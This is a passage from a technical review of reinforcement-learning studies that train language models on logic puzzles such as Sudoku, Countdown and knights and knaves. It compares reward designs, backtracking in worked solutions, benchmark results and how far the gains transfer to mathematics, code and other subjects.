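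| Tours and cycles | 3.5% | 98.2% | 52.0% | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| All | 29.6% | 93.1% | 62.1% | 49% | 50% | 58% |

Almost all of the improvement came from obeying the constraints more often. The trained model's feasible answers got much better only on subset problems, and GPT-4o's were still clearly better on graph structure, scheduling and tours. These results may understate the improvement in answer quality, because the untrained model probably found feasible answers mainly to the easier problems, but the trained model was still far from having learned to optimise.

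In separate runs on the travelling salesman problem alone, the share of valid tours rose from 4% to between 97% and 100%, but the average quality score never exceeded 29, which means the model's tours were more than three times as long as the solver's. If the cities were scattered at random over a square, visiting 50 of them in random order would score about 22. The model had learned to list every city once, but there was little evidence that it had learned to find short routes.

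The quality reward did little to change this. When Li and colleagues removed the solver's solution from the reward, 90% of tours were valid and the average score was 25.6, or about 28 per valid tour, much the same as with the quality reward. One reason may be the way GRPO compares answers. Suppose four of eight tours are invalid, two score 0.25 and two score 0.35. The total rewards are −0.5, 1.25 and 1.35, and the advantages are −1.00, +0.94 and +1.05. GRPO therefore reinforces the better valid tours only slightly more than the worse valid ones. Once all eight tours are valid, quality alone decides the advantages, but a model limited to 4,096 tokens has little room to compare routes through 50 cities.

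Ordering the training from easy to hard, known as a curriculum, also made little difference. It raised the average tour score by 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the mix of difficulties. Xie and colleagues found a similarly small benefit with knights and knaves. Training for several epochs (passes through the data) mattered more. The share of feasible answers was 72.6% after one epoch and about 93% with the staged version that followed, though the staged version also seems to have trained for longer.

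On five tests outside the training problems, the model's average rose from 50.4 to 53.6. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on a test of following instructions, while the gain on logic was 1.2 points. This also suggests that much of what the model learned was to do exactly what the prompt asked.

### Worked examples of backtracking

RLVR cannot reinforce a search strategy that the model never tries. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested whether SFT could supply the strategy first. They began by applying reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training a separate model on each of eight tasks. In Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using given numbers, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 47.9%. On logic grids it rose only from 25.4% to 26.5%, and on nine-by-nine Sudoku it stayed at zero. The Sudoku reward levelled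 off at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the right format, so the model had learned only the format.

Next, they fine-tuned new copies of the model on short solutions that the trained models had written, then repeated the reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. This helped on most tasks, but they couldn't do it for Sudoku because no model had produced a correct solution to imitate.

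For Sudoku and Countdown, they therefore used a program that searches depth-first, trying one option at a time and returning to the last choice when it reaches a dead end. They turned its searches into written solutions with a chosen number of dead ends. Each dead end gave one backtrack, in which the text notes the failure, goes back and continues correctly. They wrote similar solutions for ARC-1D, where the solver has to work out the rule that changes one row of numbers into another. All the scores below are from after reinforcement learning:

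| Backtracks in the worked solutions | ARC-1D, Qwen 3B | Countdown, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 7B | Sudoku, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked solutions | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

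Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks in the training examples: none for ARC-1D, one for Countdown and at least five for Sudoku. The best number was the same for all three models on ARC-1D and on Countdown, and a later Countdown test with the newer Qwen3.5-2B also found one backtrack best. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse after training on perfect worked solutions than after training on none, perhaps because it learned to commit to its first idea.

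The link with difficulty is less certain than the link with backtracking because it rests on three very different tasks. Cai and colleagues rank ARC-1D as the easiest, but reinforcement learning alone did much better on Countdown. The ARC-1D examples also name the kinds of rule the puzzles use, which may explain the jump to 90% better than the absence of backtracking does.

Two further tests show that the examples need to contain reasoning about the puzzle at hand, even if that reasoning goes wrong. Solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked nearly as well as correct ones on most tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, correct and incorrect solutions led to final scores within three points of each other. But when the researchers paired each puzzle with the solution to a different one, reinforcement learning barely worked.

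Other researchers have since run into the same problem at the start of training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles from Simon Tatham's free collection. The model could solve almost none of them, so nearly every answer would have earned the same reward. The researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, then applied reinforcement learning.

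### Larger puzzle collections

Training on one puzzle may produce a model that is good only at that puzzle, so other teams built collections of many puzzles. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote generators and checkers for most of the 35 tasks in *SynLogic*, which include Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with a variant of GRPO, without SFT. The table compares the trained models with the base models and the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. KOR-Bench and BBEH are reasoning tests that other researchers built.

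| Test | 7B base | 7B instruct | 7B after RLVR | 32B base | 32B instruct | 32B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic puzzles | 2.8% | 9.0% | 44.4% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 52.9% |
| KOR-Bench | 11.6% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| BBEH | 3.8% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 25.5% |

After RLVR, the trained models scored 35 to 41 points higher on the puzzles than the instruction-tuned models. Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles in a way that made a large gap likely. The hardest were at a level that DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could solve at least once in ten tries, and the easiest were at a level where chat models succeeded no more than half the time. The 7-billion-parameter model had an easier set of puzzles, so the two columns of SynLogic scores do not show the effect of model size. Even after the researchers made the tasks easier, that model never solved a training puzzle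 in eight of them, including Minesweeper, so they removed those eight. The 32-billion-parameter model kept improving across all 35 tasks.

In *Enigmata*, Chen, He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) separated distillation from reinforcement learning more clearly. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on correct puzzle solutions from DeepSeek-R1, mixed with an equal amount of mathematics. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 36 kinds of puzzle, mathematics problems, and training puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require finding the rule behind changes to coloured grids.

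| Test | Start | After SFT on R1's solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Enigmata puzzles | 12.6% | 46.6% | 62.6% |
| Ciphers | 4.0% | 62.0% | 96.0% |
| Logic | 46.4% | 71.6% | 90.2% |
| Search | 2.5% | 39.3% | 70.4% |
| Graphs | 7.3% | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Sequences of moves | 8.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 32.8% |

(The published category scores for the starting model seem to be one column out of place, with the overall score first. The table corrects for this.)

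SFT produced 34 of the 50 points gained on the whole collection, and reinforcement learning the other 16. SFT came first, so its share may include the easier gains. Reinforcement learning added most on ciphers (34 points) and on search puzzles such as Minesweeper (31 points), and nothing on graph puzzles. It also produced nearly all the improvement on ARC-AGI-1, although the SFT data included puzzles from that test's training set.

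To see how much the SFT mattered, the researchers left three tasks out of it: Countdown, Minesweeper and Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps on a grid. Countdown improved just as well without SFT. With all the tasks mixed together, the model struggled to learn Minesweeper and failed to learn Light Up, and its score on the whole collection fell from 62.6% to 46.7%. The three tasks make up less than a tenth of the test, so they cannot explain a drop of 16 points. The two runs must have differed in a way that affected other tasks too.

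Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 task generators in *REASONING GYM*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on most tasks in a category and tested it on a held-out task from the same category. Accuracy on the held-out task rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms and from 0% to 3.3% in games. They describe the games result as a new ability, but it amounts to about five correct answers across three runs of 50 problems.

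The collections have continued to grow. *RLVE* (2025) contains 400 tasks, including some that an ordinary program solves easily, such as sorting a list, because the aim is to give the model practice in reasoning. Puzzles are now also used in general training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses about 12,000 puzzles of 29 types, derived from SynLogic, alongside tasks such as programming and following instructions.

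### Reward design

The teams made different choices about how much to reward format:

| Study | Correct answer | Wrong answer, right format | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 plus quality, up to 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |

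A small format reward can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose all eight answers to a puzzle are wrong, but four are in the right format and earn 0.2. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been correct and four wrong. Training therefore strongly favors the format at first, but the format reward has no effect once every answer earns it. This explains why rewards often rise sharply in the first few steps. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of this rise to formatting, and they leave the format reward out of their test scores.

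Rewarding only correct answers avoids this, but gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer is wrong. *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses such a reward for knights-and-knaves and graph puzzles. It presents this as a modelling choice and does not claim that format rewards are useless. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies a strict version to chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move matches the reference solution. Current models rarely solve the hardest of the five puzzle levels, so the researchers exclude it from their overall scores.

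The checker can also be wrong. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Enigmata's checkers for Light Up and for a navigation task accepted only one stored solution, even though others were valid. Training with such a checker penalises some correct answers, which may partly explain why Light Up seemed so hard to learn. The researchers corrected these checkers and removed the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters. Their test has 998 puzzles, compared with 4,758 in the original and 1,901 in *SAT-RL* (2026), so Enigmata scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

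### Separating format, length and search

None of the before-and-after studies ran every control needed to separate the three kinds of gain.

| Study | SFT on the same puzzles | Equal token budgets | Other useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, on the model's own shortest correct answers | No | Base and instruction-tuned starts |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Reward with and without the solver's solution |
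| Cai and colleagues | Before reinforcement learning, with no separate score | No | Wrong and mismatched solutions |
| *Enigmata* | Yes, on R1's solutions | No | SFT with three tasks left out |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Equal training steps with and without puzzles |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | No | No | Tasks held back from training |

Format accounts for much of the gain when training starts from a base model. On KOR-Bench, SynLogic's 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.5 points higher than its base, but the instruction-tuned version of that base already scored 27 points higher without any puzzle training. Many of those points probably come from understanding the request and answering in a readable form. Format matters less in Logic-RL because the starting model could already produce readable answers, having solved 40% of the 3-character puzzles.

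Liu and colleagues also tested whether adding puzzles to reinforcement learning on other subjects helps. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming and another on the same subjects plus puzzles, for the same number of steps. The model trained with puzzles scored 65.0% on KOR-Bench and 28.6% on BBEH, while the other scored 58.6% and 18.5%. Both models had learned the answer format, so formatting is unlikely to explain the difference.

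Extra tokens alone cannot explain the gain in Logic-RL. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the original, so a rough comparison would give the original four attempts at each puzzle. On 7-character puzzles, the trained model solved 80% in one attempt, while the original solved 2%. Even with an answer key to pick out any correct answer, four attempts would raise the original's success rate to at most 8%.

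Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, once to reason before answering and once to answer directly. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the model would still give the same answer. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer in 18 of the 40 tasks. Where the reasoning had little effect and was too vague for another model to work out the answer from it, training without reasoning did about as well or better. In some tasks, including Countdown, the answer came to depend more on the reasoning during training. The study used tasks that the model could sometimes solve before training, so it left out the hardest puzzles, where written steps should matter most.

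The backtracking study offers the best evidence that the quality of the search matters separately from its length. On Countdown, solutions with one, two and three backtracks had similar token counts (796, 883 and 745), but accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.8% to 32.4%. The Sudoku comparison is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning alone produced answers of about 450 tokens, while the worked solutions without backtracks averaged 4,700. Runs that began with short reasoning also generally had limits of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the model trained without worked solutions may not have had room for a full search. With five and ten backtracks, the lengths were almost equal, yet the smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% with one and zero with the other, which looks more like an unstable training run than an effect of backtracking.

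## Transfer to tasks outside the training data

Reinforcement learning on one kind of puzzle can raise a model's score on that puzzle by 50 points or more. Its effects on other tasks are smaller, and they don't shrink steadily as the tasks become less like the training data. In several studies, puzzle training seems to help more with mathematics than with other puzzles, which would be odd if it taught a general skill at search. Much of the apparent gain in mathematics probably comes from better answer formats and from what the models learned in pretraining.

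### From one puzzle to another

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on one subject at a time. The training sets included 10,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 programming problems, 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles, and 2,400 logic grids with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The tests below are MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), knights and knaves, and the ZebraLogic grids.

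| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | Knights and knaves | Logic grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 56.4% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 0.3% |
| Base | Mathematics | 76.0% | 82.0% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Base | Programming | 50.8% | 80.5% | 13.9% | 31.2% |
| Base | Knights and knaves | 68.4% | 60.4% | 94.3% | 30.7% |
| Base | Logic grids | 69.0% | 74.4% | 16.6% | 34.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 69.0% | 82.9% | 10.1% | 31.5% |
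| Instruction-tuned | Mathematics | 72.6% | 78.1% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | Programming | 72.0% | 84.2% | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | Knights and knaves | 73.2% | 74.4% | 99.1% | 17.9% |
| Instruction-tuned | Logic grids | 69.4% | 70.7% | 14.0% | 36.2% |

The instruction-tuned model learned knights and knaves almost perfectly but got much worse at logic grids, falling from 31.5% to 17.9%. Training on logic grids raised its knights-and-knaves score only from 10.1% to 14.0%. Both puzzles often require assuming something and looking for a contradiction, so a general search skill should have carried over. Training on both sets together avoided the loss on grids, but the grid score of 36.6% was hardly better than after training on grids alone.

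The base model could probably solve about three logic grids in ten from the start but did not give its answers in the required form. Knights-and-knaves training raised its score from 0.3% to 30.7%, but programming training raised it about as much, to 31.2%, and the instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% before any of this training.

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single categories of generated task and tested it on others. Scores rose by an average of 2 points in eight comparisons that tested algorithms, graphs, games or ARC grid puzzles, and by an average of 17 points in eight that tested algebra, arithmetic, geometry or pattern recognition. Training on games, for example, raised algebra scores by 21.8 points and graph scores by 2.7. Some of the larger gains started from suspiciously low scores. Before this training, the model solved 0.8% of the geometry problems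 but 48.5% of MATH, a set of competition problems, so many of its geometry answers may have been in the wrong format.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance with Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles raised accuracy on that puzzle by 77 points, on the Enigmata puzzles by 3, and on MATH500 by 24. Training on Enigmata puzzles raised accuracy on knights and knaves by 13 points and on MATH500 by 18.

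Transfer is similarly weak on other kinds of task. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), models that take images as input improved at whichever visual puzzle they trained on, such as jigsaws or rotated pictures, but not at the others. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that had learned basic operations on search trees gained little on a harder kind of tree that requires one new operation.

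Transfer to larger puzzles of the same kind is more reliable. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, a model trained on 7 × 7 Bridges and 4 × 4 Undead puzzles also improved on 8 × 8 Bridges and 5 × 5 Undead. Logic-RL's model also handled puzzles larger than those it was trained on. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mainly makes individual steps more accurate.

### From mathematics to puzzles

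Most open research on reinforcement learning for reasoning uses mathematics and code as training data, so it matters whether such training also helps with puzzles. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on 5,000 mathematics problems raised the score on Enigmata puzzles from 2.1% to 5.9% and on knights and knaves from 21.3% to 30.3%. Training on those puzzles raised the scores to 29.0% and 97.7%.

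Mathematics training also raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's score on knights and knaves puzzles from 10.1% to 25.0%. But programming training raised it to 17.6%, so about half of the gain did not depend on mathematics. Mathematics training lowered the model's score on logic grids by almost 2 points.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on six subjects, with 3,000 examples of each. They continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that the model had time to learn the answer format. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects. Logic (including Zebra puzzles), predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables improved meaningfully only after training on the same subject. The pattern was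 similar at both model sizes.

They suggest that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out what the model already knows about them, while logic puzzles require new skills. This would explain why puzzle training helps more with mathematics than with other puzzles. The explanation is plausible, but Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so outsiders cannot check how much of each subject it contains.

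The effect also depends on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle in which robot arms move boxes to their targets, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. Their scores also moved in opposite directions on many other tasks outside mathematics. But Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

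### From puzzles to mathematics and code

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of transfer in the opposite direction, from puzzles to mathematics. They used GRPO to train a model on Sudoku, nonograms (pictures reconstructed from number clues), cryptarithms, magic squares, Zebra puzzles, graph connectivity, and knights and knaves. The reward depended on the format, the intermediate steps and the final answer, and the puzzles became harder as the model improved. Average accuracy across seven mathematics tests rose by 3.66 points, from 44.51% to 48.17%, a relative gain of 8.22%.

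Their percentages and the usual sizes of the tests show how many problems each change represents:

| Test | Problems | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3% | 20.0% | +2 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 47.5% | 55.0% | +3 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 91 | 33.0% | 47.3% | +13 |
| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 26.5% | 24.3% | −6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 32.6% | 31.9% | −5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.3% | 91.6% | −10 |
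| MATH | 5,000 | 66.3% | 67.3% | +46 |

All of the average gain comes from the three smallest tests, which have 161 problems in total. Scores fell on three of the other four. Over all 7,427 problems, the trained model solved 43 more than the original, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The gain on the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, may be real, but the average gives its 91 problems as much weight as the 5,000 in MATH.

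The choice of puzzle also mattered. Training on nonograms alone raised the average to 46.8%, while training on Zebra puzzles alone lowered it to 44.0%. With all seven puzzles, the relative gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, rated 5 to 7.5. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on problems rated below 3.5 or above 8. Wong and colleagues argue that puzzles teach systematic elimination, which helps most with medium problems, while easy ones need only calculation and the hardest need specialised tricks. But the model already solved most of the easy problems, and there were few hard ones, so the pattern could also come from limited room for improvement on the easy problems and noise on the hard ones. They also attribute some of the transferred skills to Kakuro, which was not among the seven puzzles.

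Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4 points on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems. Scores on such a small test are unreliable. Li, Pan and colleagues give the trained base model's AIME score as 20% in one table and 10% in another, though both used the same prompt format. The untrained base model also scored 10%. Logic-RL also reported gains in mathematics, and NP-ENGINE reported a small average gain outside its training problems, so some transfer seems likely.

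Programming performance usually fell. The instruction-tuned model lost 8.5 points on HumanEval after knights-and-knaves training and 12 after logic-grid training. Training on both puzzles reduced the loss to about 2 points, perhaps because the model was less likely to adopt one fixed way of answering.

### How reinforcement learning can suppress backtracking

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* examines in more detail how puzzle training affects mathematics. The study started from an OLMo 3 model that had been through SFT but no reinforcement learning. It then applied further SFT on DeepSeek's solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, using four kinds of puzzle and no mathematics in both stages. One version of the reinforcement learning added a bonus for unusual solutions. OlymMATH-Hard consists of 100 olympiad-level problems.

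| Stage | AIME 2025, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 1.5% | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzle solutions | 27.0% | 2.7% | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29.6% | 2.8% | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 28.5% | 3.2% | 36% |

Most of the improvement in single answers came from SFT, which added 17.6 points on AIME 2025, while ordinary reinforcement learning added another 2.6. The puzzles may not have been essential, because SFT also taught the model to reason at length. DeepSeek's solutions to another kind of problem might have done the same, but the study did not test this.

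The researchers used a classifier to label each passage of reasoning by its function, such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, SFT increased the average number of passages per answer from 2.8 to 19.6. Reinforcement learning then increased calculation from 4.6 passages to 8.1 but reduced hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that as the model got better at the training puzzles, its first approach usually worked, so trying alternatives rarely earned extra reward. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails, and a model that rarely backtracks may continue with it.

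The bonus rewards correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the SFT model calculates how improbable each token was, and the score s is the average over the 100 most surprising tokens. Among the correct answers to one puzzle, training then uses

reward = ordinary reward + 0.1 × (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

with the fraction limited to between −2 and 2. A correct answer whose score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean therefore gets an extra 0.15. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model cannot earn it by writing nonsense. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and hypotheses recovered to about 60% of theirs.

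The evidence that the bonus helped with mathematics is weaker. Both reinforcement-learning models solved the same 20 problems in at least one of 32 attempts. Only the model trained with the bonus solved another 16, and only the model trained without it solved another 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The study also reports the bonus model's results from the checkpoint where it did best on mathematics, which may have favoured it. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, 3 of its 24 correct answers contained the backtracking patterns the researchers looked for, so recovered backtracking cannot explain most of those successes.

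### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, examined transfer to subjects further from the training data. They compared 18 released models with the models they started from, on 16 tests of mathematics, programming, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. For each model, they calculated the average change inside and outside its training subjects:

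Δ = Σ N_t R_t (A_after,t − A_before,t) / Σ N_t R_t

A is accuracy on test t, N_t is the number of problems in that test, and R_t is the number of times the test was run. Suppose a model gains 10 points on AIME, which has 30 problems and was run 16 times, and loses 2 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems and was run once. The weights are 480 and 1,319, so the average gain is 1.2 points, whereas a simple average would be 4 points. Weighting by problems prevents the distortion seen in *LogicPuzzleRL*, but it lets the largest tests dominate the average.

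On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points inside their training subjects and lost 3.19 outside them. The loss comes largely from three models that each fell by more than 23 points, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 also got worse inside their training subjects, so a typical effect is hard to describe.

Some of these scores probably reflect unreadable answers. A finance model built on Llama 3.1 fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third right, so neither score is a sensible measure of medical reasoning.

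Because the released models differ in their training data and methods, Hu and colleagues also ran experiments themselves. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it improved at programming. The model trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse at its own subject. Losses outside the training subject are not inevitable, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere after the same mathematics training, and both gains were statistically significant.

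Hu and colleagues studied how far the gains from further reinforcement learning transfer. Their distilled model could already reason at length, and they tested no puzzles, so their results do not measure the gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on puzzles.

### Open-ended requests

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. The reward came either from a program or model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response. Their evaluations included AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with another model's answers.

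| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions on many subjects | Correct answer | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions on many subjects | Preference model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
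| Chat | Preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The choice of training prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. Chat training without reference answers raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did. The model probably already had most of the ability, and several kinds of training could bring it out. Open-ended answers improved most with chat prompts and a preference model. Mathematics training with a correctness reward also improved them a lot, but much of that gain may come from learning ordinary chat behaviour, because the base model had never learned to respond to requests.

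Yin and colleagues checked whether the judge simply preferred longer or more elaborate answers. After Arena-Hard's adjustment for length and formatting, chat training still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for mathematics training. A second judge gave lower scores but also ranked chat training first. This study didn't test puzzles either, and it limited training answers to 3,072 tokens, so it cannot show whether chat training would help with long searches.

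### Formatting, length and memorised questions

Formatting can account for much of the apparent transfer in studies that start from a base model. Yang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at about 40% on MATH500 at the start of training, whereas Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6%. After training on mathematics, science, knights and knaves or other puzzles, Yang and colleagues' models scored between 58% and 66%, still below Yin and colleagues' score for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues' results on GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, have the same problem. The model began at about 10%, although guessing would give 25%. Mathematics training raised this to 19.6%, which they count as transfer even though it is still below chance.

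Such gains can disappear when the prompt format changes. After knights-and-knaves training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt format used in training but 1.8% with Qwen's usual format. The drop reflects the change of format rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

But formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found only 1.8% of the base model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format. Mathematics training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%. They did not report the same check for programming, where formatting may matter more. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, below the 4-billion-parameter model's 58.5%, but reached 87.2% after mathematics training. The larger model was probably not worse at programming, so some of its 54-point gain likely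 came from better formatting.

Longer answers are another possible explanation, since a model that learns to write more on puzzles may also write more on mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that longer answers correlated with higher accuracy in only some subjects. In *PuzzleCraft*, however, most of the gains disappeared when the prompt asked for a direct answer, so the training had mainly improved how the model used written steps.

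Memorised test questions are a particular problem for mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, reproduced the rest of more than half of them. Given the first 80%, it correctly answered 63.8%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar test in which the model answered 58% of truncated MATH500 questions and none from AIME 2025. AIME is much harder, which exaggerates the contrast, but difficulty cannot explain how a model completes a question it has only partly seen.

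Memorised answers raise a model's score before training too, so memorisation produces a gain only if training makes the model recall more of them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) presents evidence that training can do this. After reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH500, which showed signs of memorisation, but only slightly on LiveMathBench, which did not. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, while Llama and OLMo models showed no memorisation effect. A higher MATH500 score after puzzle training is therefore weak evidence of transfer in a Qwen model.

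Stojanovski and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. They trained two small instruction-tuned models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On MATH, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama gained 1.1, while both gained 0.5 on the easier GSM8K. Memorisation is only one possible reason for the difference. The OLMo results are harder to attribute to memorisation, though most of that model's improvement in single answers came from SFT. Newly generated puzzles largely rule out memorisation, and transfer to them is usually small.

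### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) concludes that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning generalise well to other subjects, while models trained with SFT do not. It mainly compares the two kinds of training, whereas Hu and colleagues compare each model with the model it was trained from. The two findings are partly compatible, because reinforcement learning could lower scores outside mathematics but lower them less than SFT does.

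Cheng, Huang and colleagues used training data from the first of those studies and found both gains and losses after reinforcement learning. SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on all the outside tasks. The smaller Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but scored lower on many others. Solutions from a related model may be easier to learn from without harming other abilities.

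One mathematical theory explains why the same training can help with one task and harm performance on another. In this theory, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that work best on the training problems, leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, and drops the others. Suppose that on a new puzzle the model sets up equations 50% of the time, lists cases 30% of the time, and guesses and backtracks 20% of the time. If mathematics training keeps only the first two strategies, the model will list cases 37.5% of the time (30/80). It will then be more likely to solve a puzzle that requires listing cases, but unable to solve one that requires backtracking.

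Real training would rarely remove a strategy completely, and the proof assumes that the training problems have no features in common. Still, the theory fits the fall in backtracking in the OLMo experiment, and it explains why the starting model matters, since two models may initially favour different strategies. It is less useful for predicting whether mathematics training will help with a new puzzle, because a researcher would first have to know which strategies the puzzle requires and which ones the training will favour.

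## Evidence from repeated sampling and from the written reasoning

If reinforcement learning keeps some of a model's strategies and drops others, the trained model could solve more puzzles on its first attempt but fewer in a hundred attempts. Researchers look for this by comparing pass@k, the share of puzzles solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. A rise only at small k suggests that the model more reliably finds solutions it could already find, while a rise at large k suggests that it finds new ones. Other researchers read the written reasoning to see what trained models do differently.

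### How a weaker model can catch up

Suppose one model solves each puzzle in a test in 5% of its attempts. Another solves 60% of the puzzles in 90% of its attempts at each, and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per puzzle | Solves every puzzle 5% of the time | Solves 60% of puzzles 90% of the time |
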